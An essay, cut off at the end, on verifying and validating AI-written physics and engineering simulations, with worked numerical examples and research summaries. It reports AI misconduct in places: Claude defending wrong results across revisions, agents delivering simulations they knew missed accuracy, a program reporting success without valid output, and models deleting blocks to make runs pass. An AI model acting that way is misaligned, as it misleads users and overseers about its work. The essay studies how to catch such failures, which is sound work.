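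Roache (1998), in *Verification of Codes and Calculations*, describes verification as "solving the equations right" and validation as "solving the right equations", wording he takes from Boehm and Blottner. An airflow program that treats air as incompressible may solve its equations perfectly and still be useless for simulating a spacecraft re-entering the atmosphere at Mach 20. Validation needs measurements of the real system, but verification is mathematical and can be done without them. The National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) divides verification into code verification (whether the program correctly implements its method) and solution verification (how accurate a particular result is).

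### Choosing the answer first

The equation −u″ = f gives the steady temperature u along a rod heated by a source f, with both ends held at zero. To test a program that solves this equation, the method of manufactured solutions starts with a chosen temperature curve, say u = sin(πx). Differentiating the curve twice gives the source that would produce it, f = π² sin(πx). The program receives only f and should return the chosen curve.

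The program below uses central differences, which estimate the second derivative at a point from its two neighbours at distance h:

u″(x) ≈ (u(x − h) − 2u(x) + u(x + h)) / h²

```python
import numpy as np

def solve(f, n):
    h = 1 / n
    x = np.linspace(0, 1, n + 1)
    I = np.eye(n - 1)
    A = (2*I - np.eye(n - 1, k=1) - np.eye(n - 1, k=-1)) / h**2
    u = np.zeros(n + 1)
    u[1:-1] = np.linalg.solve(A, f(x[1:-1]))
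    return x, u

for n in (10, 20):
    x, u = solve(lambda x: np.pi**2 * np.sin(np.pi * x), n)
    print(n, round(abs(u - np.sin(np.pi * x)).max(), 5))
```

The largest error is 0.00827 with a spacing of 0.1 and 0.00206 with a spacing of 0.05. Halving the spacing has cut the error to a quarter. The observed order of accuracy expresses this as a power:

p = log(coarse error / fine error) / log(coarse spacing / fine spacing) = log(0.00827 / 0.00206) / log 2 = 2.0

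Theory gives central differences an order of 2, so the program passes. Roy, in *Verification*, calls this comparison the most rigorous test of a simulation code. It can expose mistakes that leave a plausible-looking curve:

| Program | Largest error, spacing 0.1 | Largest error, spacing 0.05 | Observed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.00827 | 0.00206 | 2.0 |
| Holds the rod at zero one grid point in from the left end | 0.309 | 0.156 | 1.0 |
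| Halves the heat source | 0.496 | 0.499 | 0.0 |

With the misplaced end, the program still converges to the right answer, but too slowly, and with the halved source it never converges to it. The test can be very sensitive. Roache describes a commercial groundwater program in which a less accurate formula in a single corner cell lowered the observed order for the whole problem to 1.

The tester does not need to read the program. Roache considers reading the source code neither necessary nor sufficient for verification. He and his colleagues developed the method partly because they had about 1,800 lines of dense Fortran that nobody could check by reading. A symbolic algebra system had written the code, using what he calls artificial intelligence methods. The same reasoning applies to a long program from a language model.

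The choice of solution determines which mistakes the test can find. Because sin(πx) is zero at both ends, a program that ignores the end temperatures would pass. The curve 1 + sin(πx) has the same source but its ends are held at 1, so that program would be wrong by 1 at every point inside the rod, on every grid. Roy advises choosing a smooth function for which every derivative in the equation is non-zero and no term dominates the others. It need not be physically realistic. Roache warns that some faults can still go undetected, such as those that appear only with certain combinations of options, or a number declared as the wrong type, which gives correct results only when its value is whole.

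### Refining the grid on a real problem

Passing such a test doesn't show how accurate the program is on the problem someone wants solved. To estimate that, people run the problem on several grids and see how the result changes as the spacing shrinks. For the heated rod, the peak temperatures with spacings of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025 are 1.008265, 1.002059 and 1.000514. The first change is 0.006206 and the second is 0.001545, about four times smaller, so the observed order, calculated without the exact solution, is again 2.

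The last change also gives an estimate of the error left in the finest result:

error ≈ 0.001545 / (2² − 1) = 0.000515

The true error is 0.000514. Roache's Grid Convergence Index multiplies the error estimate by a safety factor of 1.25 for careful studies with three or more grids, or 3 for studies with only two grids. With a factor of 1.25, the peak is 1.0005 ± 0.0006.

An estimate of numerical error applies only to the quantity it was computed for. The National Research Council considers solution verification useful only for specified quantities, because an average over a whole region may converge on a much coarser grid than a steep gradient at one point does.

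The error band can also miss the true value. Dovelos (2026), in *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers*, refined a grid in FEniCSx, a widely used simulation package, for a problem whose true answer was 93.9503 ohms. The band computed with a safety factor of 1.25 ended at 93.9499 ohms. Roache reserves that factor for cases where the observed order of convergence matches the theoretical one, and here the observed order was only about 1. His factor of 3 would have included the true value.

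### Converging on the wrong answer

Suppose the rod also loses heat along its length, so the equation should be −u″ + 10u = f. A program that leaves out the loss prints the same three peaks as before and converges to 1, but the correct peak is 0.497. Refinement only compares the program's own results at different resolutions, so it can't reveal a missing term.

A manufactured solution can reveal the missing heat-loss term, but only if the tester starts from the right equation. Substituting u = sin(πx) into −u″ + 10u = f, which includes the heat loss, gives f = (π² + 10) sin(πx). With this source, the faulty program's error is 1.03 on the coarse grid and 1.02 on the fine one. If the tester instead starts from −u″ = f, as the program does, the program passes the test. This mistake is likely when one model writes both the program and the test.

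AI systems can now run these tests themselves. *Large language models for partial differential equation workflows* (2026) describes an agent that writes code for manufactured solutions and their sources and then runs the convergence study. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics* (2026) audits a collection of solvers using sources derived by symbolic algebra, which avoids differentiation errors. *AutoNumerics* (2026) handles equations with no known solution by substituting the computed result into the equation and measuring what is left over, which should be close to zero. All three methods take an equation as given, so they can't show that it is the one the user meant.

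Dovelos tested how far apart convergence and correctness can be. The task was to calculate the electrical impedance between an electrode and ground, through heart tissue and blood. Dovelos took a correct program that Claude Opus 5.5 had written and planted five one-line bugs, one at a time:

| Planted bug | Impedance reported (true value 93.95 ohms) |
|---|---|
| One outer boundary insulated instead of grounded | 94.16 |
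| Only the bottom face of the electrode connected | 390.9 |
| Conductivities of tissue and blood swapped | 136.7 |
| Weighting for the circular geometry missing | 0.393 |
| Factor of 2π missing from the current | 590.0 |

All five programs converged as the grid became finer. Checking the size of the answer would reveal the error in the fourth program, but not in the first, whose answer is off by only 0.2%.

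An independent checker caught all five bugs. It reads the program's output and a written specification of the problem, but not the program itself. First, it compares the boundary values with the specification, which exposed the first two bugs. Then it calculates guaranteed limits for the true impedance. A voltage field with the right boundary values can't have less energy than the true field, which sets a lower limit. A current that conserves charge sets an upper limit in a similar way. For the program with swapped conductivities, the limits were 88.62 and 93.98 ohms, so its result of 136.7 ohms had to be wrong.

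The same study tested two programs written by Qwen 3.8, a much smaller open model. One fixed the voltage on the electrode but never used it in the equations, so every point away from the boundaries stayed at zero volts. Its answer converged but was wrong by a factor of about 1.5 million. The other produced no valid numbers but still ended with the exit code that signals success. Three AI-written programs, counting the correct one, are too few to show how often this happens.

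The method gives guaranteed limits only for equations that are linear and don't change over time. In 2012 the National Research Council found no comparably tight limits for problems that are nonlinear or combine several kinds of physics.

### Reading the equation out of an input file

Many engineers don't write their own solver. They use an established one and describe the problem in an input file, which AI models can also write. In Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, the solver is MOOSE, an open-source program for problems that combine heat, fluid flow and mechanics. Its input files suit automatic checking because each block called a "kernel" adds one known term to the equation. These two blocks describe heat spreading along a steel rod over time:

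```
[Kernels]
  [storage]
    type = HeatConductionTimeDerivative
    variable = T
  []
  [conduction]
    type = HeatConduction
    variable = T
  []
[]
```

Together they encode

ρc ∂T/∂t − ∇·(k∇T) = 0

where T is temperature, ρc is the heat needed to warm a given volume by one degree, and k is the conductivity. In one of the paper's examples, a model asked for exactly this left out the first block. MOOSE ran the file without complaint and jumped straight to the final steady temperatures, with no warming or cooling along the way.

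Song and colleagues built a table that gives the terms for 762 of the 766 kernels in their reference files. A program looks up every kernel in a generated file and lists the resulting terms, along with the boundary conditions, starting values, coefficients and treatment of time. It then compares this list with the intended one, without using a language model. Variable names can differ because the program matches variables by the terms that act on them.

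The result is the Intent Fidelity Score:

score = 1 − (total weight of failed checks / total weight of all checks)

A missing time term has a weight of 4 because it changes the type of equation. A wrong main term has a weight of 3, a wrong type of boundary condition 2, and a wrong value 1. If the list for the rod had only the two terms and two end conditions, the weights would add up to 4 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 11, and a file without the time term would score 1 − 4/11 = 0.64. The weights reflect expert judgement, but the method also led to an improvement under equal weights, though a smaller one.

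### The 220 cases

MooseBench, the benchmark in the same paper, has 220 requests written in ordinary engineering language. Nearly half are about heat conduction, and the rest cover flow through porous rock, elasticity, plasticity and the growth of microstructures in materials. Each request states the geometry, material values and boundary conditions. An expert wrote a reference input file for each request, and the program reads the intended equation from that file.

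When three models wrote the files without feedback, 56% to 66% of the files had a wrong or missing boundary condition, and 25% to 40% had a missing or extra term. The researchers then compared two kinds of feedback. In one condition, the model received information from the failed run and a general instruction to fix any problems. In the other, it received a list of the differences between the equation in its file and the intended one. Both conditions used the same software to fill in routine details. A file counted as solving the wrong physics if it ran but scored below 0.85:

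| Model | Feedback | Ran | Ran with the right physics | Ran with the wrong physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Execution only | 83.2% | 43.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Equation | 91.4% | 60.0% | 31.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | Execution only | 82.3% | 42.3% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Equation | 86.8% | 56.8% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Execution only | 74.1% | 35.0% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Equation | 87.7% | 60.0% | 27.7% |

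The percentages are shares of all 220 cases. After execution-only repair, about half of the files that ran had the wrong physics. With equation feedback, about a third still did. The test for "ran" was lenient, since a file passed if MOOSE began solving before the first error or showed no error within two seconds.

Execution-only repair can make a file worse. When MOOSE reports an undefined reference in a block, the easiest repair is to delete the block. In one elasticity problem, a model removed the terms for the stress in the material, and the score fell from 0.61 to 0. In another case, the model responded to a small mismatch in a material property by restructuring the whole file and dropping two of its three boundary conditions, which lowered the score from 0.90 to 0.41. The prompt for this condition gave no guidance on physics, so a better one might avoid some of these deletions.

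With equation feedback, a model first extracted its own list of terms and boundary conditions from the request, and the program compared the model's file with that list. The model never saw the expert's list. This matches real use, where no expert file exists, but it means a misread request goes uncorrected. The final files were closest to the expert's when the model had extracted the equation well. An engineer who can't write a MOOSE file may still be able to read the extracted list and correct it before the model writes any code.

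### What the score misses

The Intent Fidelity Score covers the structure of the equation. It doesn't show whether the grid is fine enough, whether the solver converged or how large the numerical error is, so someone still has to refine the grid.

It is also poor at detecting wrong numbers. Among 766 faulty files written without feedback, 12.5% had errors only in coefficients or material properties, and these scored 0.94 on average. If a model writes a conductivity of 0.3 instead of the requested 3, heat spreads ten times too slowly, but the equation has the right form. Song and colleagues ran 30 pairs of simulations, each with one correct file and one altered file, and all of them converged. Structural errors clearly lowered the score, but some wrong coefficients left it near 1 even though the simulated temperatures or displacements were far from correct.

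Equation feedback raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's average score for terms from 0.74 to 0.92 but lowered its average score for coefficients from 0.75 to 0.63. The other two models showed the same pattern.

A second measure, the Material Consistency Score, helps fill this gap by counting the share of coefficients and material properties that match the reference. Of 176 sampled files where the comparison was possible, 32 had a high structural score and a low material one. When the researchers gave a model the list of mismatches for 22 such files, the average material score rose from 0.32 to 0.99. The material check needs a reference with explicit values, and both measures need a solver whose input shows the equation. Early tests on four other simulation languages worked, but OpenFOAM, a popular fluid-flow program, doesn't expose its equations in the same way.

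### Workflows that leave the checks to fixed rules

Several simulation systems from 2026 similarly avoid relying on the AI model to check its own work. *HEPLocalAgent 1.0* (2026), which sets up particle-collider simulations, runs all its checks in ordinary code because the model is the least dependable part of the system. It warns that a workflow can pass these checks without being a meaningful calculation. *MarkovSim* (2026) builds a simulation in steps and accepts each step only after reading properties, such as the number and type of grid elements, back from the simulation model it has built.

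Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi (2026), in *Reliability by Architecture*, measured how much such rules contribute. Their system prepares simulations of underground carbon dioxide storage for the simulator GEOS. Claude Sonnet 4.6 interpreted the request and wrote the parts of the input file that no rule covered. The researchers tested four versions of the system, each with 20 attempts at two flow problems:

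| Version | Files with a valid structure | Simulations accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 5 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Documentation and example files added | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Rules that correct structural mistakes added | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Rules that calculate starting conditions and well settings added | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

To be accepted, a simulation had to finish, pass checks on its physics and match the request. With documentation alone, the model could write valid files, but the starting pressures or well settings in them were still wrong. Rules now calculate these values from the requested quantities and the properties of the chosen fluid, so the model no longer has to estimate them.

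Checks against the request matter as much as checks on the physics. Some early files set the injection rate at 5 or 10 kilograms of gas a second instead of the requested 2. They still passed a mass-balance check because the stored gas equalled the injected gas. In another test, the researchers gave the sealing rock the permeability of the storage rock, which lets fluid through far more easily. With the input checks switched off, the simulation finished and passed every check on its results. Comparing each layer's permeability with the request would have exposed the error.

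Taverniers and colleagues also limit what the model may change when a run fails. During development, a model rewrote a whole file to remove warnings and also removed the event that started the solver, so the simulation ended without taking any time steps. The system now makes one small edit to a copy of the file and checks that the rest still works. With this method, it repaired all three faults that the researchers planted and left the correct files unchanged.

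The perfect score in the last row probably overstates how well the system would handle new problems. The researchers developed the rules using the same two flow problems, and each new kind of physics needs new rules and checks from an expert. They verified GEOS itself on a simpler problem with a known solution, the slow settling of wet soil under a load. On the finest grid, the largest errors at the sampled times were about 1% or less. For their two most complex simulations, which combine fluid flow, rock deformation and faults, they have not yet shown that the results converge as the grid is refined.

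## Validating AI-written simulations

Measurements are needed to test whether a simulation's equations describe the real system, because verification does not test this. Oberkampf, Trucano and Hirsch (2003), in *Verification, Validation, and Predictive Capability in Computational Engineering and Physics*, define validation as determining how accurately a model represents the real world for its intended uses. The same simulation can therefore be valid for one purpose and not for another.

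### Comparing a simulation with measurements

A simulation's intended use determines which results matter and how accurate they have to be. An error of five degrees may not matter for choosing insulation but could ruin a batch of hardened steel. In its simulation handbook, NASA (2026) advises engineers to set the acceptable error before they compare anything, because tight budgets and the results themselves can otherwise influence what people accept.

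Measurements have errors too, so comparing a simulation with a measurement requires an uncertainty for each. Suppose a simulation predicts 84 ± 2 °C and a thermometer shows 80 ± 3 °C. The ranges, 82 to 86 and 77 to 83, overlap, and NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) requires at least that for a favourable comparison. But if the errors are independent, their combined uncertainty is √(2² + 3²) ≈ 3.6 °C, which is less than the 4 °C difference, so the simulation probably overestimates the temperature. For this reason the handbook recommends a statistical test when the ranges barely overlap. A vague prediction such as 84 ± 20 °C would also overlap with almost any reading.

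People often adjust uncertain numbers in a simulation until it matches the measurements, which is called calibration or tuning. Oberkampf and colleagues note that engineers who study vibrating structures commonly call this validation, although it only shows that the model can fit the data. A good fit may even hide missing physics. Suppose a steel rod in a room at 20 °C loses heat both to the air and by radiation, but the simulation includes only a loss proportional to the temperature difference. Someone tunes that loss to match a measurement at 100 °C. With typical values for air and steel, the heat loss in watts per square metre is:

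| Rod temperature | Real loss | Simulated loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 °C | 1,340 | 1,340 |
| 200 °C | 3,740 | 3,020 |
| 800 °C | 67,600 | 13,100 |

The tuned number compensates for the missing radiation, but only near 100 °C. NASA suggests tuning on part of the data and testing on the rest. That would not reveal the error if all the measurements came from rods at 100 °C, but one held-back reading at 200 °C would show that the simulation is 19% too low.

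A simulation's domain of validation is the range of conditions in which it agrees with measurements. Outside that range, its accuracy depends on whether its equations still describe what happens, which those measurements can't establish.

### NASA's levels of evidence

NASA first wrote its standard after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. It relies heavily on simulations because it often can't test a spacecraft in the conditions it will face. The 2024 version grades the evidence for validation from 0 to 4:

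| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 4 | Every result agrees with measurements of the real system, in its real environment and over its whole operating range |
| 3 | All important results agree with measurements of the real system in a representative environment, over much of its range |
| 2 | Some important results agree with measurements of a similar system |
| 1 | The purpose is clear and the underlying concept is sound |
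| 0 | Not enough evidence |

At levels 2 to 4, a more detailed simulation that itself meets the level can stand in for measurements. NASA lets each project set its own required level, but the project must report any shortfall to the people making the decision. A report must also give the uncertainty of the results or state that no estimate exists. Engineers who use a simulation outside its domain of validation must attach a warning that explains which limit they exceeded, by how much and with what consequences.

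The handbook's example of level 4 is a program that predicts the current from the International Space Station's solar arrays when other parts of the station shade them. The program simplifies the station's shape and includes little of the light that nearby hardware reflects. Its predictions nevertheless matched data from the station in orbit.

The handbook also covers AI models, which can be the simulation, supply its inputs or automate part of the work. In each case NASA wants an assessment of how the AI affects the credibility of the results. For an AI model that predicts a system's behaviour, the evidence should include where the training data came from, how engineers built the model, and how it performs on data it was not trained on. Outsiders often can't inspect the training data, even for models whose weights are public, and NASA warns that this may make evaluation impossible.

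The standard mostly doesn't cover chatbots that only assist with the work. But when a chatbot writes conventional simulation code, people can test the simulation in the same way as one written by a person. For example, they can compare a predicted temperature with a thermometer reading without access to the chatbot's training data.

### Growing graphene in six stages

Graphene is a sheet of carbon one atom thick. Manufacturers can grow it by passing methane and hydrogen over copper foil in a hot tube at low pressure. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026) describes how a researcher trained in electrical engineering simulated such a reactor in MOOSE, a program the researcher had not used before. The researcher worked with GPT-5.4 and later GPT-5.5, and separately with Claude Opus 4.6.

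When the researcher asked for the whole simulation in one prompt, neither assistant produced one that converged. The researcher then built it in six stages and set a test for each stage in advance:

| Stage | Test |
|---|---|
| 1. Temperature | 300 K at both ends and 1,273 K in the heated zone |
| 2. Methane transport | No loss of methane when nothing reacts |
| 3. Gas flow | Speed at the centre is twice the inlet speed, within 1% |
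| 4. Heat and flow together | Gas speeds up as much as its falling density requires |
| 5. Methane in expanding gas | Mass balances within 1%, with no loss when nothing reacts |
| 6. Graphene growth | Coverage stays between 0 and 1, and methane balances within 0.3%; with reactions off, stage 5 returns |

The test without reactions exposed an error that looked like chemistry. When the assistants had no guidance from published research, both chose an equation that ignored the gas's density. Let Y be methane's share of the gas, ρ the density and u the velocity. If Y is the same everywhere, a steady flow should leave it unchanged, and the correct term is zero because the gas conserves mass:

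∇·(ρuY) = Y ∇·(ρu) = 0

Without the density, the term becomes

∇·(uY) = Y ∇·u

which is not zero, because the gas expands about fourfold as it heats up. The program therefore removed methane to balance the equation. The simulation converged and showed a small loss of methane around the copper, exactly where a real reaction would use it up. In another version, which effectively left out the flow's effect on methane, the methane in the heated zone fell to 27% of its inlet value. Switching the reactions off showed that neither loss was real, since there was no chemistry left to cause it. Once the equation included density, the difference between inlet and outlet fell below 0.01%.

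Claude made a different set of errors even after the researcher had given it the required equations. Its first version of the growth stage omitted the factor that slows growth as graphene fills the foil. Claude added the factor, but a later version inverted the formula for gas density. The simulated graphene then covered 98.5% of the copper in half a second, about 200 times too fast.

Claude defended its results across three revisions. It argued from the Damköhler number, which compares the speed of a reaction with the speed at which gas arrives, and its arguments became more elaborate when the researcher questioned the result again. The arguments were coherent, and the simulation kept coverage between 0 and 1 and balanced mass almost perfectly. None of the tests for stage 6 concerned speed. A short calculation from published values does:

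expected time ≈ carbon needed to cover the foil / rate of deposition

This gives a time on the order of 100 seconds, so half a second had to be wrong. The researcher eventually found the errors by checking the code term by term.

### The inlet speed that was four times too high

GPT set the speed of the gas entering the tube at 14.6 metres per second. The correct value follows from the flow rate, pressure, temperature and size of the tube. At the reactor's low pressure, 100.5 cubic centimetres of gas a minute, measured at standard conditions, expand to about 1,750 a second. The tube's cross-section is 5.07 square centimetres, so the speed is

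1,750 / 5.07 = 345 centimetres per second, or 3.45 metres per second

The wrong value passed the stage 3 test because that test compares the speed at the centre with the speed at the inlet. If the inlet speed is four times too high, so is the speed at the centre, and the ratio stays the same. The error survived 13 more prompts.

A test set in advance can still be the wrong one. The centre speed is twice the average in a round tube but 1.5 times the average between flat plates. The final model's flat two-dimensional geometry represents flow between plates, so a test that expects a ratio of 2 would be wrong for it.

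### What one case can support

Chiang and He's case shows that these failures can happen and how they escape notice, but not how often they happen. One person built one kind of reactor and also classified the failures. The version of GPT changed partway through, and the assistants have since been succeeded by newer ones. Chiang and He conclude that GPT tends to carry wrong numbers forward and Claude to defend wrong equations, but they acknowledge that these patterns come from a single case. The evidence that asking a model to check its own equations makes matters worse is even weaker, because it comes from one episode.

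The false methane loss is stronger evidence because both assistants produced it and part of the mistake returned when Claude had guidance. That guidance, four instructions drawn from published research, did reduce the prompts needed for the final stage from 23 to 2 for GPT and from 11 to 4 for Claude.

The finished simulations passed all six stages, but Chiang and He did not compare the simulated growth rates with measured ones. They took the reaction rates from published estimates or the assistants' suggestions, and adjusted one by a factor of 53 to make the deposition plausible. On NASA's scale, this is level 1 evidence at best. Chiang and He describe the results as illustrations rather than predictions of how fast graphene would grow.

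### A motor that creates energy

Agreement with measurements can also mislead. In *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models*, Frochte and Schmidt (2026) gave AI agents descriptions and measurements of five devices and asked for simulations in Modelica, a language for modelling physical systems from standard components. They tested 16 models, much as a company might test work from an outside engineering firm.

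One device was a battery-powered motor that turned a load. An agent's simulation matched the measured current and speed to within 1.03 times the sensor noise. It did equally well on an experiment held back from tuning and on five others that no agent had seen. A customer applying the usual standards would accept the simulation. But in the first experiment, the simulated motor drew 32.9 kilojoules of electrical energy and delivered 62.1 kilojoules of mechanical energy.

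In a motor of this type, a single constant k links the electrical and mechanical sides:

voltage generated by the turning motor = k × speed

torque = k × current

The electrical power converted is k × speed × current, and so is the mechanical power produced. The agent tuned k separately in each equation and got two different values. The measurements couldn't reveal this, because the circuit obeys

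battery voltage = resistance × current + inductance × rate of change of current + k × speed

Dividing the voltage, the resistance, the inductance and this k by the same number leaves the current unchanged. The agent's values were all too low by a factor of about 1.87, and they would have fitted further measurements of current and speed just as well. Measuring the battery's voltage would have exposed the error, as would comparing the energy going in with the energy coming out.

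The simulations that passed for this device had at least 13 different structures and two kinds of friction. Simulations that agreed within the measured range diverged outside it. An engineer predicting how a redesigned motor will behave therefore has to examine the parts of the model as well as its fit to the data.

Most failures were much easier to detect. Forty-six simulations used the permitted components and carried their tuned values but missed the required accuracy on the simulated devices. Forty of these also missed it on the data the agent had used for tuning. The agents had been told the noise level, so they could have found the problem with a single division. About half of their reports mentioned the mismatch, but the agents delivered the simulations anyway. When Frochte and Schmidt stated the required accuracy in the task in a follow-up, the agents compared their results with it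 and more simulations passed. Two combinations, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, had solved the first four tasks every time without being given the required accuracy.

### Factory simulations that run and answer wrongly

Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira (2026), in *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design*, tested how well AI agents write factory simulations that follow parts from one event to the next, such as a machine finishing a job or a vehicle arriving. They wrote 18 tasks, ranging from single machines to published production lines, and set the criteria for a valid simulation before any agent started. A separate program judged how each simulation behaved, without using the agent's own report.

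The agent built a valid simulation in 93 of 108 attempts, taking about two minutes each. The other 15 simulations ran to the end but gave wrong answers, so a check that only built and ran the simulations would have approved all 108. Other checks caught some of the errors, but only a comparison with reference models caught them all.

In a larger test, an agent rebuilt a published simulation of a robotic welding workshop twice, once in the researchers' own simulator and once in ordinary Python code. Comparing the results exposed an error in the published simulation, which experts had built. After the researchers corrected it, the agent's versions agreed with it to within 1%.

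This agreement shows that the programs implement the same description of the workshop. It doesn't show that the description matches the real workshop. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira leave that comparison to the person who commissions the model. The same agent wrote both new versions, so they could share a misreading of the description.

### Automatic attempts to prove a result wrong

A physical law can rule out a simulation result even without measurements or a reference model. *AutoMOOSE* (Manna, Chan and Sankaranarayanan, 2026) automates such tests for simulations of how the internal structure of metals changes. One of its six agents, the Skeptic, checks every finished run against conservation laws, known limiting cases and scaling relations, which describe how one quantity should change with another.

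Copper consists of many small crystals, called grains, and when it is hot the larger grains grow at the expense of the smaller ones. If N₀ is the number of grains at the start and N the number after time t, theory gives

1/N − 1/N₀ = kt

where k depends on the temperature. If 100 grains shrink to 50 in an hour, 33 should remain after two hours. A simulation that still had 50 would break the law, though an expert might have to explain why.

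AutoMOOSE wrote valid input files for all 25 test tasks. Nineteen runs finished and showed grains growing, and 15 of those followed the growth law closely and passed the Skeptic's tests. Without these physical checks, the other four would also have looked usable. Manna and colleagues traced the unsuccessful tasks to two faults in the part of the system that writes input files. In a second kind of simulation, where iron and chromium separate, the total amount of material should stay constant, and it drifted by only 6.3 parts in a million.

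Such tests can reject a simulation but can't validate it. In a set of 1,000 runs, AutoMOOSE recovered the energy barrier that controls grain growth to within 1%, at 0.228 electronvolts against 0.230. But the researchers had put in the 0.230 value themselves, so the match shows that the programs are consistent and doesn't test whether copper behaves this way. Rejecting runs that break an expected law is also risky when the law itself is in doubt, because a system that kept only runs obeying the growth law would discard the evidence if a real metal departed from it.

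### Whether anyone can validate a model of nature

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argue in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* that nobody can show that a model of a natural system is true. They were concerned with public policy, particularly the use of simulations to show that a nuclear waste site would be safe.

Their argument starts from the difference between closed and open systems. A mathematical proof is closed because its premises contain everything that bears on the conclusion. A groundwater model is open because it requires values for how easily water passes through the rock everywhere, but people can measure this only in some places, usually on a much smaller scale than the model's blocks of rock. The measurements also rest on assumptions.

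If a model disagrees with observations, something in it is wrong, though it may be hard to tell what. A model that agrees with them may still be wrong, because different models can produce the same output and errors can cancel each other. In the simulated motor, for example, the wrong values for voltage, resistance and inductance cancelled out in the current.

Oreskes and colleagues also question tuning a model on half the data and testing it on the other half. In their field, the test usually fails and the modellers tune again, so the second half becomes tuning data too. Even a model that matches all past data may fail later, because small errors can grow over time and conditions can change. They accept that agreement with many varied observations makes a model more probable, and call this confirmation.

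Engineers can accept most of this and still validate models, because they claim only that a model is accurate enough for a stated use, not that it is true. Oberkampf and colleagues use this definition of validity, and NASA's handbook likewise says that no model represents a system exactly. The model of the space station's solar arrays is false in several known ways, but it predicts current well enough for planning, and engineers can keep checking its predictions against the station.

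This reply works when people can measure the system under the conditions that matter, but not for a waste site, where the purpose is to predict the distant future. Oberkampf and colleagues list similar engineering cases, such as the failure of a full-size reactor containment building, which nobody can test. Engineers can compare parts of such a model with laboratory experiments, but the prediction remains an extrapolation, and NASA's rules would require a warning on it.

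## What code adds for a human or AI reviewer

When an analysis can't be checked against measurements or a known answer, a reviewer has to judge it by examining it directly. With the code, the reviewer can read the steps that prepare the data, look at the table each step produces, and change an assumption and rerun the program. Few experiments have tested whether this access helps reviewers catch more errors.

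### How analysts check an analysis

Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, watched 22 professional analysts judge an AI system's answers to questions about real datasets. The analysts could read the code and a plain-language explanation, and could sort and filter the tables at each stage. More than half had only basic programming skills or none.

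In 41 of 52 reviews, the analysts began by working out what the program did. When they noticed a possible problem, they often looked at the data. One analyst found a brand called "Nivea Men" in the tables that the program had missed when it looked for "Nivea". Another saw that an average price was not a number, opened the original table and found that the program had used the wrong column name.

An invented example from the same paper shows why the intermediate tables matter. Someone asks how many items bought in November customers returned. The program adds up the quantities in the returned orders and answers 5, but the person wanted the number of different products, which is 2. The line that adds up quantities looks reasonable, but a reader who sees only two rows in the table of returned orders will wonder where the 5 came from. Changing one line to count products fixes the error.

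Following the program's steps can also mislead a reviewer. One analyst used the AI system's code and explanation to work out what the result should look like, then accepted a wrong answer because it matched that expectation. The analysts couldn't ask the AI system further questions, so the study provides little evidence about reviewers who can.

### When a clean run is the whole review

Many people stop much earlier than Gu's analysts did. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, analysed 506 accounts from researchers, nearly all in the United States, of one task they had done with an AI tool. These are some of the checks they mentioned:

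| Check | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Looked at the output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Compared with a known result | 7.5% |
| Ran a set of tests | 2.8% |
| Asked a colleague | 2.0% |

Some respondents probably checked more than they reported. But their confidence in their own judgement was associated with how much they trusted the tool and themselves, and had no reliable link to the checks they reported. A person who feels sure of a program may therefore have done nothing more than run it.

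Seeing code and explanations can itself raise trust. In *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, Hugie, Irger and colleagues (2026) observed ten scientists who study how cells are arranged in tissue as each used an AI agent on their own images. All ten said code and an explanation would not be enough to trust a result they couldn't see. Yet those who had seen the code rated its effect on their trust at 3.6 out of 5 on average, and the explanations averaged 3.9.

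One scientist noticed unusually large cells and attributed them to the type of tissue, when in fact the agent had chosen an unsuitable method for drawing the cell boundaries. Hugie and colleagues did not measure how many errors the scientists caught, so the study can't show whether the added trust was deserved.

*Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (Hugie et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which software engineers who received full explanations reported average trust of 3.99, compared with 3.41 for those who received none. The paper cites earlier work in which explanations made people accept AI advice more often whether or not it was right. It also cites a study in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking was worth the effort, which suggests that code helps most when it is easy to use for checking.

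### Teams with and without sight of the code

In the largest controlled comparison, run in 2024, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams (*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, 2026). Each team had seven hours to reproduce results from a published social science article, look for coding errors and propose further tests. Some teams worked without AI, and some used ChatGPT as they liked. The rest had to do everything through ChatGPT, and the organisers asked them not to read the article, code or data themselves.

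| | No AI | With ChatGPT | Led by ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average minutes to reproduce them | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

A major error was one that could affect the article's claims, such as a mistake in building a main variable. Teams that could open the code found more of these than teams that saw it only through ChatGPT. The gap could come from the third group's lack of direct access to the code or from its reliance on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which were poor at this work. Agents have since become good at rerunning published code, so the 37% is out of date.

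The difference between the first two groups is harder to dismiss because both had the code. The teams with ChatGPT found fewer than half as many major errors as the teams without it. They found slightly more minor errors, though that difference could be chance. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites a controlled study of expert developers with a similar result. With AI-written reviews, the developers noticed more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time.

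Even with the code, the average team across all three groups missed about 85% of the errors already known to be in its article.

### What a review costs

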